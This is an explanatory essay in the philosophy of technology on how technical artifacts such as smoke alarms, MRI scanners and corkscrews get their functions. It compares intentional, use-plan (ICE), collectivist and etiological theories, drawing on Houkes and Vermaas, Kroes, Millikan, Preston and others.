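# Purpose, function and context of use in the analysis of technical artifacts

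## What an artifact is for, how it works and where it is used

A technical artifact is an object or system that people make for a practical end. *Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2010) gives examples ranging from aspirin tablets and wooden clogs to nuclear submarines. A full description of an artifact covers its purpose (the end somebody wants to reach with it), its function (what it is supposed to do), its operation (the physical or computational process by which it does it) and its context of use (the people, practices, surroundings and other equipment on which success depends). People mix these up in everyday speech, mostly without harm, but the differences matter when something goes wrong and people have to decide whether the device broke, somebody misused it, or it worked as its makers intended in a place where that didn't help.

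Philosophy of technology long dealt with the effects of technology on society and culture, and a branch that studies engineering and its products directly emerged only in the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. Most philosophers start from the definition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, under which an artifact is an object that somebody made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. This excludes wood shavings because nobody makes them intentionally, a stick that someone throws for a dog because nobody modified it, and the scraps of a page that someone tears up for no reason because they serve no intended purpose. Some cases are unclear. People who keep walking the same line from kitchen to vegetable garden produce a path unintentionally, and it is hard to see why that path should differ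 in kind from an identical one that somebody trod on purpose. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concludes from such cases that "artifact" is not useful as a theoretical term. The definition still works well enough for devices that engineers design and factories produce.

### Four questions about a smoke alarm

The purpose of a household smoke alarm is for the people in the house to get out alive if there is a fire. Its function is to sound a horn when smoke is present.

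Smoke alarms commonly use one of two designs to detect smoke. In a photoelectric alarm, a small lamp shines across a dark chamber, and a light sensor sits outside the beam, so it stays dark in clean air. Smoke particles scatter some of the light onto the sensor, and above a set threshold the circuit switches on the horn. In an ionisation alarm, a speck of radioactive material charges the air between two electrodes, so that a tiny current flows. Smoke particles attach themselves to the charged molecules, which reduces the current and sets off the horn.

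The alarm also depends on its setting. Someone has to put it where smoke will reach it and keep a charged battery in it. Someone also has to hear the horn, know what it means and have a way out.

Purpose, function, operation and context of use can vary separately. Photoelectric and ionisation smoke alarms have the same function but operate differently. A school that installs a smoke alarm in a toilet to catch pupils smoking changes its purpose but not its function or operation. A rope ladder under a bedroom window shares the alarm's original purpose of keeping people safe in a fire, but has a different function. In a deaf person's bedroom, an unchanged alarm will still detect smoke and sound its horn, but it won't wake the sleeper.

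Function cannot always be separated from context of use, because context sometimes helps determine the function. Röhl and Jansen (2014), in *Why functions are not special dispositions*, discuss a device that transfers heat from one fluid to another. The device always behaves the same way, but its function is to heat in one surrounding system and to cool in another.

Röhl and Jansen also describe a formal model that builds context into every function. In this model, a function has preconditions, a goal state, and a role that some object plays in getting from one to the other. They grant that the preconditions are real but doubt that anybody would want to list them. For legs to carry an animal from A to B, the animal must be at A and not already at B, nothing must be in the way, and so on, possibly without end. Similarly, "It sounds when there is smoke" assumes that the alarm has a battery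 and a clean chamber, that the air moves, and much else that usually goes unstated. The description is also true of an alarm in a house that never burns, since, as Röhl and Jansen point out, a safety mechanism has its function whether or not it is ever needed.

### Direct and ultimate aims

The word "purpose" can also refer to two different aims. An MRI scanner is for making images of the inside of the body and for diagnosing patients. In *Technological Understanding*, De Jong and De Haro (2025) call the imaging the direct aim, which is the result that the artifact itself delivers. They call the diagnosis the ultimate aim, which that result serves.

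Their definition of an artifact has three components, written ⟨X, P, a⟩. X is the physical structure, which in the scanner is the superconducting magnet, the coils that correct its field, and the gradient system that picks out a region of tissue. P is the physical phenomenon that the structure produces, here a digital image considered only as a material object, before anyone interprets it. The direct aim, a, is the same output considered as something wanted, here a medical image made to a given specification for a doctor to read. The definition leaves out the ultimate aim, A, which here is to examine organs without cutting. Doctors had that aim long before scanners existed, one artifact can serve several ultimate aims, and the ultimate aim can change while the artifact stays the same. Because A is left out, the alarm in the school toilet is, on this account, the same artifact as the one on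 the landing.

An artifact can therefore achieve its direct aim completely and its ultimate aim badly. How well a serves A is a matter of degree, and de Jong and De Haro call it a normative question. They expect the fit to be imperfect in most cases, because designers usually settle for a solution that is good enough rather than survey every possible one. For example, making a loud noise in the presence of smoke is a good enough way to get people out of a burning house, but it doesn't ensure that they leave.

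An artifact's "ultimate" aim is not necessarily the last in the chain. De Jong and De Haro sometimes describe the scanner's ultimate aim as non-invasive examination and sometimes as improved diagnosis, which itself serves treatment. Where to end the chain is a choice. The useful distinction is between what the device delivers by itself and what also depends on a person, such as a doctor or a sleeper who wakes up.

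Different people also need different parts of the description. In a companion paper, *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, de Jong and De Haro (2025) classify ways of dealing with technology by whether the aim and the artifact are already given. Someone operating a device starts with both, a designer has the aim and must find the artifact, and an innovator must find both. A taxi driver can understand a car well enough to drive it but not well enough to fix it when it breaks down. Many users of a laser need to reason only about its direct aim, a concentrated beam, and can leave the physics of stimulated emission to the people who build it.

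### The dual nature of technical artifacts

An artifact has a physical side (structure and operation) and a side that refers to what people want. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) turned this idea into a thesis and a research programme at Delft. They observe that people think about the world in two ways, as physical objects in causal interaction and as agents who represent the world and act in it, but technical artifacts don't fit wholly into either.

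A complete physical description of a smoke alarm would cover everything that happens when smoke drifts in, including the pressure waves from the horn and the slight warming of the circuit board, but it would not identify the noise as the device's purpose and the warmth as a by-product. Kroes and Meijers argue that the concept of function never appears in physical descriptions. Their evidence is that artifacts can perform their functions well or badly, and that such judgments make sense only where there are agents with aims. A description purely in terms of aims also fails, because a function requires an adequate physical structure, which an empty plastic disc lacks however much someone wants it to detect smoke.

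The point about the empty disc is hard to dispute. The claim that function belongs only with agents and their aims is more open to objection, because biologists say that some hearts pump badly without supposing that anyone intended hearts to do anything. Kroes and Meijers know this and complain that philosophers have modelled artifact functions on biological ones, when the idea of function originally came from artifacts. Their complaint about method is fair, but it does not show that norms require intentions, and some theorists of function deny that they do.

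The thesis also did not explain how the two sides connect, which was what the programme set out to find. If functions are something added to a physical object, we need to explain how they relate to anyone's mind, and if they exist only in the minds of designers and users, we need to explain how they attach to a particular object. Structure and function only partly constrain each other, since one structure can serve several functions and different structures can serve the same function. *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (2011) accepts the core idea but objects that its defenders limit the intentional side to function. People also have other intentions about the things they make, such as how they look or what they symbolise.

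### Ends from inside and ends from outside

Statements about what a thing is for are called teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. The classic source is Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of cause and used houses and statues to explain them. A house has a material cause (bricks and timber), a formal cause (their arrangement), an efficient cause (the builder's work) and a final cause (the shelter it was built to provide). Someone who says that an alarm has a horn "to wake people" is naming a final cause.

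Aristotle thought that nature had final causes as well, and his distinction between the two cases still shapes the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on technology, he held that natural things grow, move and reproduce from principles inside them, whereas an artifact owes its existence as an artifact to human aims and to forms in the maker's mind. If a buried wooden bed sprouts, it will produce a shoot of the tree, because the wood has an inner principle of growth that the bed, as a bed, lacks. In the usual modern terms, an end that a thing has of itself is intrinsic, and one that it gets from somebody else is extrinsic. The smoke alarm's end is entirely extrinsic, because only the people in the house have something to lose in a fire.

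Final causes later became an embarrassment in biology but stayed respectable for artifacts. Houkes and Vermaas remark that this apparently satisfied everyone, but they think the appearance is deceptive. If an artifact gets its purpose from outside, someone has to explain who gives it that purpose. A smoke alarm has a designer, a manufacturer, a buyer and perhaps a legislator behind it, and they may want different things. Whether naming a purpose explains anything that the causes leave out is a separate dispute.

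### Proper functions, accidental functions, types and tokens

Artifacts have many effects that are not their functions. Artiga's example in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* is the hum of a laptop fan. People also use artifacts in ways nobody planned, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb or setting a plate under a potted plant. Holding food is the plate's proper function, which it has as a plate and keeps even when it is in the cupboard. Catching drips is an accidental function, which it has for as long as somebody uses it that way.

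There is disagreement about how to distinguish an artifact's proper function from an accidental one. A common view is that the designer's intention fixes the proper function and a user's private intention the accidental one. But the distinction becomes less obvious when an accidental use spreads until everyone has forgotten the original. Frequency of use doesn't settle the matter either. Houkes and Vermaas point out that society attaches different sanctions to different departures from proper use. Standing on a chair is fine, standing on a swivel chair over a staircase draws disapproval, and driving a car into a shopfront is a crime. Manufacturers also make the distinction in their warranties, with clauses that exclude improper use.

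Proper functions usually belong to a type, which is a general design or model, rather than to a token, which is a particular object. This helps explain why a smoke alarm with a dead sensor is still supposed to detect smoke: it is a token of a type that does. Röhl and Jansen note that the philosopher Christopher Boorse, who explains functions by what a part contributes to a system's goal, has to appeal to the normal function of the type to set aside flukes and deviant tokens. The distinction also separates faults in one token, such as a bad solder joint, from faults in the whole type, such as a chamber that lets in insects. Replacing the alarm with another of the same model will not fix a fault in the type.

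Some types of artifact are defined only by what they are for, and others also by how they work. A "cutter" is anything for cutting, while a "knife" cuts with a blade, so a water jet that cuts steel is a cutter but not a knife. Similarly, "smoke alarm" names a function, while "ionisation alarm" also specifies how the alarm works. The Stanford entry on technology calls the first sort functional kinds and the second artifact kinds. It adds that an artifact kind requires some real success, so perpetual motion machines are not an artifact kind, even though many people have designed them.

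### Function as a normative notion

Calling function normative means that it sets a standard an artifact can fail to meet. A smoke alarm that stays silent in thick smoke falls short of that standard, whereas a stone that doesn't roll downhill has not failed at anything.

The philosopher Maarten Franssen, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Technical Functions*, separates this standard from a moral one. Opening a paint can with a Phillips screwdriver is wrong only in the instrumental sense that the tool will not do the job smoothly. Similarly, calling a knife good for a murder judges how well the knife suits that purpose without judging the purpose itself. On Franssen's analysis, "this alarm malfunctions" means that the alarm does not behave as its designers meant it to and that people have a reason not to use it as designed. The reason need not be decisive, since a poor alarm may be better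 than none. Likewise, if a car is good, only somebody who is going somewhere has a reason to use it on that account.

Moral obligation arises when an artifact changes hands. A maker who sells an alarm with instructions predicts how it will behave, and Franssen argues that these predictions have the force of a promise. So "the alarm ought to sound" can mean that evidence from testing justifies expecting it to sound, or that the buyer has a right to an alarm that sounds.

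The difference matters for a deflationary view that Röhl and Jansen attribute to Franssen, on which the normativity of functions is just rational expectation. They object that people also rationally expect a dropped stone to fall, and the stone has no function. The idea of a promise would answer this objection for artifacts, since no seller promised in instructions that the stone would fall, but it doesn't help with organs such as hearts.

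### What a theory of function has to deliver

A theory of function is meant to explain what gives an artifact its function. Houkes and Vermaas treat developing one as an engineering problem. They collect plain facts about how people use artifacts, turn them into four specifications, and ask that their theory be judged only against those. They admit that their choice of specifications is partly arbitrary and invite anyone who dislikes it to build a theory that meets a different list.

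- A theory must separate a limited number of lasting proper functions from passing accidental ones, so that the alarm is for detecting smoke even while somebody uses it to catch smokers.
- It must allow for malfunction. An alarm with a dead sensor should come out as a smoke alarm that fails, and not as a disc with no function.
- It must give new inventions the right functions. The first smoke alarm ever built was already for detecting smoke, though it had no predecessors and no customs of use.
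- It must tie function to physical capacity, in that there has to be some support for the claim that a thing has a given function, even if it is broken or has the function only for an afternoon.

Two requirements on the list are in tension. A broken alarm must keep its function without the capacity to perform it, but function must also be related to capacity. Röhl and Jansen report that Houkes and Vermaas see this tension and claim to have resolved it for artifacts, partly by requiring that whoever ascribes a function has justified beliefs about the object. Justified beliefs can be false, however, so support in this sense does not guarantee that the object has the capacity.

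Other authors want more from a theory of function. Artiga wants it to allow for what the philosopher Beth Preston calls phantom functions, which no object of the kind has ever been able to perform. For example, the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, has the function of warding off the evil eye, even though the evil eye does not exist. Anyone who finds this convincing will have to greatly loosen the link between function and physical capacity. Artiga also wants a function to help explain why the object exists and has its structure. Röhl and Jansen would like one theory to cover both organs and devices, but suspect that no theory can meet every demand at once.

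No theory has yet met even the original four requirements to general satisfaction. In an earlier version of their argument, Vermaas and Houkes held that theories which derive function from a history of copying cannot account for new inventions, and that only a theory based on intentions could satisfy the whole list. *Of marigold beer* (2003), a reply to them, argues that intention-based theories, including theirs, fail the first requirement, which is to distinguish proper from accidental functions.

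## Functions fixed by the plans of designers and users

On the common-sense view, a smoke alarm is for detecting smoke because somebody designed it to do that. The intentional theory develops this view, holding that an artifact's function is the effect that people intend it to have. The theory easily gives new inventions the right functions and excludes unintended by-products. It also avoids the idea that a device has ends of its own. Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, gives this as the reason most philosophers of the subject start from minds. Whatever is purposeful about a television can then be explained by the purposes of the people who make and watch it, which are much less puzzling.

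### Why the designer's intention is not enough

In the simplest form of the theory, an artifact's function is whatever its designer intended it to do. This definition is too broad, because an empty plastic disc that somebody sincerely meant to detect smoke would have that function, just as a real alarm with a fault does.

The philosopher Peter McLaughlin comes close to accepting that result. On his view, as Kroes reconstructs it, an agent's beliefs and desires give an object its function, regardless of whether the beliefs are true, whether the desires are rational, or what the object can physically do. Kroes objects that if he tries to staple papers with his telephone, he certainly intends it to staple, but nobody would want to conclude that the telephone has the function of a stapler.

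The simplest form also rules out too many later uses. According to Houkes and Vermaas, Alexander Graham Bell developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, and later engineers adapted it for general communication. If Bell's intention had fixed the telephone's function permanently, calling a friend would still fall outside that function. Vaccari (2013), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, adds the examples of text messaging, which began as a side feature of mobile phones, and the diagnostic use of X-rays, which came out of an accidental discovery. He grants that an intentional theory could treat the X-ray case as an accidental function that became fixed through repeated use, but he thinks that in such cases human intention comes late and takes over a process that has already begun.

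Designers, makers and owners want different things from the same object, so an intentional theory also needs a way to pick out which of these wants bear on its function. A company may produce a mobile phone to increase its market share, and may care about this more than about anything else the phone does. But as Houkes and Vermaas (2009) point out in *Produced to Use*, nobody groups the phone with cars and laptops as market-share enlargers.

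### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas identify the functions of artifacts through use plans. A use plan is a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal and that involves handling objects other than their own body. To make fresh coffee, for example, one puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds, and continues until the coffee is made. This series is a use plan for every object handled along the way, including the grounds and the percolator.

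The use plan for a smoke alarm might be to fix it to the ceiling where smoke will reach it, fit a battery, press the test button every month, and get everybody out when the horn sounds. The last step doesn't involve touching the alarm, but the others would be pointless without it. So the plan connects what the device delivers to what its owner wants, or in de Jong and De Haro's terms, the direct aim to the ultimate aim.

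On this account, using an artifact means carrying out such a plan, and designing means working out a plan and communicating it to other people. Describing a new object for somebody to build, which Houkes and Vermaas call product designing, is a secondary and optional part of designing. They admit that this gives up the common intuition that designers bring new things into existence. In return, their account can handle uses discovered after an object already exists. Whoever worked out that a low daily dose of aspirin helps to prevent blood clots, and told people about it, designed a new plan for an old tablet. Houkes and Vermaas are even willing to count parents who use a telephone to listen in on a sleeping child as designers.

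*Collective intentionality and the social status of artifactual kinds* (Pearce, 2016) summarises an existing account of product designing. The designer believes that nothing with the wanted capacity exists yet, and describes an item that would have it. She believes that certain components, each with its own capacity, would together produce the wanted one. She then intends to pass the description on. If a component doesn't exist either, she or somebody else repeats these steps for it. A maker follows a plan for building the item, while a manufacturer devises such plans and helps to supply what they call for. For the first photoelectric alarm, the description would have covered a lamp, a sensor, a dark chamber and a horn, of which perhaps only the chamber was new.

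Plans also provide standards for judging how people use artifacts. Use is rational if it carries out a plan that makes practical sense, and proper if it carries out a plan with recognised social standing, typically because acknowledged designers devised the plan and passed it on. Either kind of use can occur without the other. Putting a smoke alarm in a school toilet to catch smokers may be rational, but the maker doesn't recommend it. If the maker's instructions are to fix the alarm in a corner that smoke doesn't reach, people who follow them use the alarm properly but get no protection.

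None of these judgments refers to function. Houkes and Vermaas conclude that function is a less basic notion than many philosophers have assumed, and they use this conclusion against the view that an artifact's essence is its function. If people can describe use and design without the notion of function, then functions are not fundamental to artifacts. If people need the notion, they also need plans to explain what functions are, so plans are more fundamental.

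### The definition, clause by clause

Houkes and Vermaas's theory of function is, strictly speaking, a theory of when someone is justified in ascribing a function to an object. They call it the ICE theory, after the three older theories it borrows from: the intentional theory, the causal-role theory (a function is a contribution to a larger system) and the evolutionist or etiological theory (a function comes from a history of selection and copying).

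Let x be the object, Φ (phi) something it may be able to do, p a use plan for x, and A an account of how x behaves. Relative to p and A, an agent a has justification for ascribing to x the function of Φ-ing if and only if:

- I: a believes that x can Φ, and also that p achieves its goals partly because x can Φ.
- C: a can use A to justify both beliefs.
- E: either a has communicated p to others and vouched for these beliefs, or a has received p together with testimony that its designer holds them.

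One person has just bought a smoke alarm and read the leaflet. Another wants to paint a room, can't get the lid off the can, and reaches for a flat-bladed screwdriver.

Clause I concerns their beliefs. The householder believes that the alarm can sound a horn when smoke reaches it, and that following the leaflet will get the family out partly because of that. The battery, the stairs and the family's ears contribute too. The second belief also excludes capacities that don't contribute to the escape. She knows that the horn can annoy the neighbours, but she doesn't believe that anyone's escape depends on annoying them. The decorator believes that the steel blade can act as a lever, and that pushing it under the rim and pressing down will open the can partly for that reason. A doctor who hands out a placebo doesn't satisfy this clause, because she doesn't believe that the pill can do what she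 tells the patient it does.

Clause C rules out the plastic disc. However sincerely its owner believes in it, he has no account of how an empty disc could react to smoke. An engineer's account of a real alarm would include the optics of scattered light. The householder's would be less detailed, perhaps based on the leaflet and a horn that sounds when he presses the test button. The decorator has handled enough steel to know that it won't snap. A horseshoe hung over a door for luck fails the clause, and so does the nazar, the amulet against the evil eye. Anyone who shares Artiga's view that a theory should allow for phantom functions will therefore find the clause too strict. But its strictness depends on what counts as A, and the formula alone sets no minimum. If a grandmother's word counted as an account of how horseshoes behave, the horseshoe would pass.

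Clause E adds a historical condition. The householder meets it because the alarm came with the leaflet and the maker's assurance that the alarm works. The design team meets it because it wrote the leaflet. If the decorator's father taught her to lever off lids with a screwdriver, or if she teaches an apprentice to do it, she can justifiably ascribe that function to the screwdriver, relative to that plan. If she thought of it alone and never tells anybody, she can't, even though the lid comes off just as well. Many people know that a light switch can set off an explosion in a room full of gas, but detonating gas leaks is not a function of light switches as long as nobody has devised and circulated a plan for it.

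To distinguish what an object is for from the many other things it can do, Houkes and Vermaas require that people selected it for a role and passed the plan on. One round of communication is enough, so a new invention can have a function before any later versions of it exist. But the requirement is awkward for solitary users. On a strict reading, a hermit who builds a fish trap, catches fish in it and never meets anyone has no justification for calling it a trap.

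### One object, several plans

In this theory, a function is always relative to a plan. Aspirin is a painkiller when someone takes a high dose for a headache and a blood thinner when someone takes a low dose every day. A smoke alarm in a school toilet has the same capacity as one on a landing, but a caretaker can ascribe that capacity to it as a function relative to a different plan. Even so, a screwdriver that a decorator uses to open cans does not become a can opener in any lasting sense. Houkes and Vermaas suggest that naming an object after one function indicates which of its known plans is privileged.

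If what counts as an artifact is relative to a use plan, it is unclear whether a tea bag dipped in a cup and one left to draw in a pot are different artifacts, since the two plans contain different actions. A worse problem is that if every object in a use plan were an artifact, almost everything would be one, including Jupiter, which space engineers use to speed up probes, and taxi drivers, whom travellers use to get to their hotels.

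So they add that somebody must have intentionally produced the object, for this purpose or another. Production then separates artifacts from natural things, and plans sort artifacts into kinds. They concede that nobody has a satisfactory analysis of production. If producing means working from raw materials, a driftwood raft is not an artifact. If any physical change made for a practical purpose counts as producing, Jupiter is an artifact after all, because each passing probe slightly shifts its orbit.

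### Ascribing a function and assigning one

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson noticed that "ascribing" a function to an object can mean two different things. He can tell a friend that the object in his violin case is a shoulder rest, which states a belief about it. He can also decide to start using a particular cushion as a shoulder rest, which gives the cushion a function it didn't have before. Kroes uses this distinction and keeps the word "ascription" for the statement, which can be true or false. He calls the decision an "assignment", which can succeed or fail.

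The same person often both assigns a function to an artifact and ascribes that function to it, as when an inventor makes the first corkscrew and declares it to be one. But the two acts can be centuries apart. The people who made and used an ancient tool assigned it a function, and may have had no interest in knowledge. An archaeologist who digs up the tool and finds it strange ascribes a function to it, and wants to get it right.

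Kroes uses the distinction against the ICE theory. Houkes and Vermaas claim that functions depend on minds, and they base this claim on clause I, but that clause concerns beliefs about what the object can do and what it contributes. Such beliefs describe the object and can't give it a function, just as believing that a mountain is high doesn't make it higher. Kroes argues that if functions depend on minds, it must be because people assign them. He suggests that this assignment could be found in clause E, when a designer selects an object for its capacity. This change looks easy to make, since Houkes and Vermaas already say that designers select objects to play a role in a plan.

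Fraud shows why the repair is necessary. A seller might knowingly ship empty alarms with convincing packaging and leaflets. The buyer believes that her alarm can detect smoke, has ordinary grounds for thinking so, and has received a plan with an assurance that its designer believes in it. She meets all three conditions, so her ascription is justified. But it is hard to accept that it is true, because the alarm cannot detect smoke and its makers never meant it to.

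It is harder to say what turns an attempted assignment of a function into a real one. Performing the function is not enough, since a coin can turn a screw without being a screwdriver, although it is for driving screws while it is used that way. Performance does not seem necessary either. When Kroes presses the broken switch of a television, he assigns it the function of showing pictures, and it is still a television even though it shows none. Yet failure did seem to count against the telephone as a stapler. Kroes proposes that functions depend jointly on assignments and physical properties. He leaves open the exact conditions that would classify the coin, the telephone and the television correctly, and calls finding them the hard problem.

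Vaccari objects more broadly that the Delft programme never explains what artifacts themselves are. In his view, it explains what justifies people in ascribing functions and treats the artifact's material only as a limit on what they may ascribe. This criticism is fair to the ICE definition as it stands, but less fair to Kroes, who tries to give a theory of having a function and includes physical structure in it.

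### Who decides

The ICE theory gives designers priority, but it counts anyone who devises a plan and passes it on as a designer, so this priority excludes fewer people than it might seem to. Bell has priority for the hearing aid, later engineers for the general telephone, and inventive parents for the baby monitor.

Which of these plans is standard depends in large part on society. Houkes and Vermaas observe that the proper use of the Rhine varies with local regulations. In some places it is a source of cooling water for industry, and people may not swim or fish there. In others it is a place to swim, and factories may not drain their waste into it. Beth Preston's charge that intentions cannot distinguish proper from accidental functions looks right to the extent that, in the ICE theory, the distinction depends on a plan's social standing.

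The philosopher Amie Thomasson gives makers more authority. She imagines an artisan who makes the first object of a new kind and thereby decides what matters for belonging to that kind, so the artisan can't be completely wrong about what she has made. Houkes and Vermaas doubt that this applies to modern products, because their designers, makers and manufacturers often have incomplete or conflicting ideas of what they are producing.

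Pearce replies on Thomasson's behalf that a team can share an intention without agreeing about the product, as long as the members jointly intend to carry out a plan, each doing a part, and believe this of one another. He describes Honda's *waigaya*, a kind of meeting in which everyone has equal standing and the participants dispute every idea, sometimes for years, until they leave with a list of who does what by when. He also holds that once a product is on the market, its users join the group and help determine what it is. This last step is the weakest because the shared plan and division of roles that unite an engineering team are hard to find among the millions of people who own a smoke alarm.

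Other accounts give users the same role as makers in determining function. For John Searle, something is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one, or regard it as one. Kroes objects that Searle cannot explain why a coin used to turn screws is not a screwdriver. Another problem would arise if each user had the final say over an object's function. A dead smoke alarm used to hold down papers would then be a working paperweight and no longer a faulty alarm.

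Franssen's position gives a role to both designers and users. Schyfter (2009), in *The bootstrapped artefact*, quotes two remarks from Franssen's work on the normativity of artifacts. The first is that, in ascribing functions, "design often defeats performance". The second is that whether a person has a reason to use an object depends on her goal and on the object's physical capacities. So design usually determines an object's function, but not always. A screwdriver is for driving screws however many cans it has opened. But the designer has no special say in whether someone has a reason to use the screwdriver, and a decorator opening a can has as good a reason as a carpenter driving a screw. If asking what a thing is for means asking what people have reason to do with it, the answer changes with their goals.

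### Functions made by a community

Schyfter thinks that all previous accounts misidentify the source of function. He works in the Strong Programme, a school in the sociology of scientific knowledge. A cat is a cat whatever people call it, while the leader of a group is the leader only as long as the members treat that person as one. In a scheme that Schyfter takes from the philosopher Martin Kusch, artifacts fall between the two. The shaped piece of metal in a waiter's pocket exists regardless of what anybody thinks, but it is a waiter's corkscrew only because a community refers to it and uses it as one.

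On this view, the corkscrew's function is wholly social. People who had never seen a corked bottle might use the corkscrew as a drill, and nothing in the metal would show that they were wrong. Removing corks is its proper function because enough people in a community recognise it as such, and each of them relies on the others doing the same. Schyfter calls such facts "bootstrapped". The community also enforces the recognised function. A shop assistant will correct a customer who points at a corkscrew and asks for a handsaw, and a waiter learns which ways of opening a bottle are acceptable.

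Schyfter's best evidence is that standards for artifacts go beyond a bare statement of function. A corkscrew that shreds the cork still opens the bottle, but it is a bad corkscrew because people don't want cork in their wine. This is true, but it doesn't favour communities over designers, since a designer's plan can also aim for wine without cork in it. His charge that the Delft authors treat function as fixed and essential does not apply to Houkes and Vermaas, who argue at length that functions are not essential and make them relative to plans.

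Four members of the programme answered him in *Dual-nature and collectivist frameworks for technical artefacts* (Houkes, Kroes and colleagues, 2011). They compare the two approaches and find that they overlap a good deal. Both account for the most typical cases of artifact use to much the same extent, though in different words. The approaches give different results for one-of-a-kind artifacts and for types that are defective as types, and the four argue that their own framework handles these cases better.

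Such cases are hard for a collectivist. Suppose an engineer builds a rig for a single test and takes it apart afterwards. No community has a practice of using such rigs, but the engineer's plan gives this one a function straight away. Or suppose a firm brings out a wholly new kind of warning device and, because of an error in the drawings, no unit ever works. No practice of successful use ever develops that could set a standard, yet the buyers can rightly complain that the device doesn't do what it is for.

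A collectivist can reply that engineers form a community with practices of their own, and that most defective models belong to a familiar wider kind. A smoke alarm whose chamber lets in insects, for example, falls short of what people expect from smoke alarms. The appeal to plans still has the advantage for new and one-of-a-kind artifacts. The two sides differ less than their terms suggest on how an old artifact acquires a new proper function, because Houkes and Vermaas also rely on social recognition there.

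### What else people want from an artifact

In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Krist Vaesen objects that the Delft authors reduce the human side of an artifact to its function. The objection applies to Schyfter as well. Vaesen begins with Franssen's view that a good drill is one that gives people who need to drill a reason to use it. This view is incomplete because people choose among several means to the same end, and they have other ends that the tool may damage.

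Microsoft Word, OpenOffice Writer and LaTeX all produce text documents. People choose among them for their reliability, price, ease of use or compatibility with existing files, or because they approve of open-source software. The 1983 version of Word can still prepare documents, but few people would now call it a good word processor.

Side effects can matter more than any of this. In the 1920s Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted hair by directing X-rays at the client's face for four minutes, often once a week for several months. The treatment worked, but it also caused radiation damage to the skin and cancers, and the US Food and Drug Administration prohibited it in the 1940s. One could include safety in the function, so that a hair remover is for removing hair safely. Vaesen replies that there would be no end to such additions, since a shaver should also not electrocute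 anyone or make as much noise as an aeroplane, and a description that listed them all would be uninformative.

Makers also have aims of their own, and Vaesen finds it naive to suppose that designers mainly want to help their customers. In 1986 the firm W&T Avery replaced a shop scale it had introduced in 1983 with a model that did the same job but had four main components that workers could add one after another from above. This saved assembly time, storage and floor space, which mattered to Avery but not to the shopkeeper. BMW set up a pilot recycling plant in Landshut in the late 1980s, and what its engineers learned there led to cars with fewer materials and with joints that can be taken apart, changes that do not make the cars better to drive. By one estimate, Microsoft released Windows 95 with more than 13,000 defects that it had decided to fix later, because it was profitable to be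 early on the market.

It is unclear how much of this counts against use plans, and Vaesen presents his argument as a supplement to the programme. Houkes and Vermaas can account for the Tricho System without revising the function they ascribe to it. They judge plans by whether they are practically rational, and a plan that removes facial hair but causes skin cancer is not. They can treat the choice among word processors similarly, since people with different goals and files have reason to follow different plans.

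The manufacturer's aims are harder to accommodate, because Houkes and Vermaas set them aside when they decline to class a phone as a market-share enlarger. That is reasonable when asking what the phone is for, but it makes it harder to explain why an artifact has its structure. In 1841 Joseph Whitworth drafted a standard for screw threads with an angle of 55 degrees and a rounded tip. William Sellers simplified it in 1864 to 60 degrees and a flattened tip. His screw became the American standard because it was easier to make, not because it held things together better, so the plan for using a screw doesn't explain the 60-degree angle that most screws still have.

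## Functions fixed by a history of copying or by a role in a larger system

Most screws have a 60-degree thread because Sellers's version was easy to make, which led other manufacturers to copy it. According to the etiological theory, this kind of history determines function. A thing's function is the effect for which people (or, with organs, natural selection) kept reproducing earlier things of its kind, whatever any designer had in mind. According to the causal-role theory, a part's function is what it contributes now to a larger system, regardless of its designer or history. Beth Preston argued in 1998 that artifacts need both kinds of function, a view that Shaw (2016), in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, treats as one of three prominent pluralist positions.

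### How copying fixes a function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan worked out the best-known version of the etiological theory. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough definition with two conditions. A thing with a proper function must meet one of them, and meeting one is almost enough. The first condition is about copies, and for a smoke alarm it works like this:

1. Earlier alarms sounded when smoke reached them.
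2. They did so because of certain features, such as a light sensor placed outside the beam in a dark chamber.
3. Partly because those alarms sounded in smoke, manufacturers made more alarms with the same features.
4. An alarm that leaves the factory today is one of these copies. It exists partly because its predecessors sounded in smoke, so sounding in smoke is what it is supposed to do.

So the history of copying sets the standard that today's alarm can fall short of.

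Defining function by a history of copying handles broken devices well, which Millikan considers the account's main advantage. An alarm with a cracked solder joint has the same history as the working alarms beside it on the shelf, so it has the same function. Millikan asks why a can opener that can't open cans still counts as a can opener. A common origin with working can openers explains this. Resemblance can't explain it, because a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar, and nobody could list the properties that a useless can opener must share with a useful one.

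The theory also excludes by-products. Earlier alarms slightly warmed their own circuit boards, but nobody made more alarms for that reason. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, mentions a survey in which three in ten paper clips got lost and only one in ten ever held papers together. Holding papers is still their function, because it is the reason people keep making them.

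The drawback is that two physically identical things can differ in function. Millikan imagines a cosmic accident that assembles a molecule-for-molecule double of you. On her definition, the double's heart is not for pumping blood, because it has no ancestors. She compares the double to fool's gold, which fools even people who know what "gold" means. Her definition is meant to identify what functional things have in common, as chemists did for water when they found that it is H₂O, rather than what people have in mind when they say "function". The double is only a thought experiment, since nothing as complicated as a living body has ever appeared without the right history. That answer is reasonable for hearts but less so for artifacts, because inventors keep producing complicated things that have no ancestors of the same kind.

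### Beer, forks and basset hounds

Preston's case against grounding functions in designers' intentions rests on the distinction between proper and accidental functions. Users have intentions too, and a gardener who sets out a saucer of beer to trap slugs has as definite a purpose as the brewer had. If purposes were enough, beer would be for drowning slugs in the same sense that it is for drinking. On a theory like Preston's, the difference is that people keep brewing beer because others drink it.

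Eaton also makes the metaphysical argument that a maker's goals may help bring an object into existence, but only something like magic could put those goals inside it. This is not very persuasive. An intentional theorist can reply that an object's function need not be inside it, just as a bicycle can belong to somebody without any trace of ownership in its frame. The argument would also count against basing functions on a history of copying, since that history isn't inside the object either.

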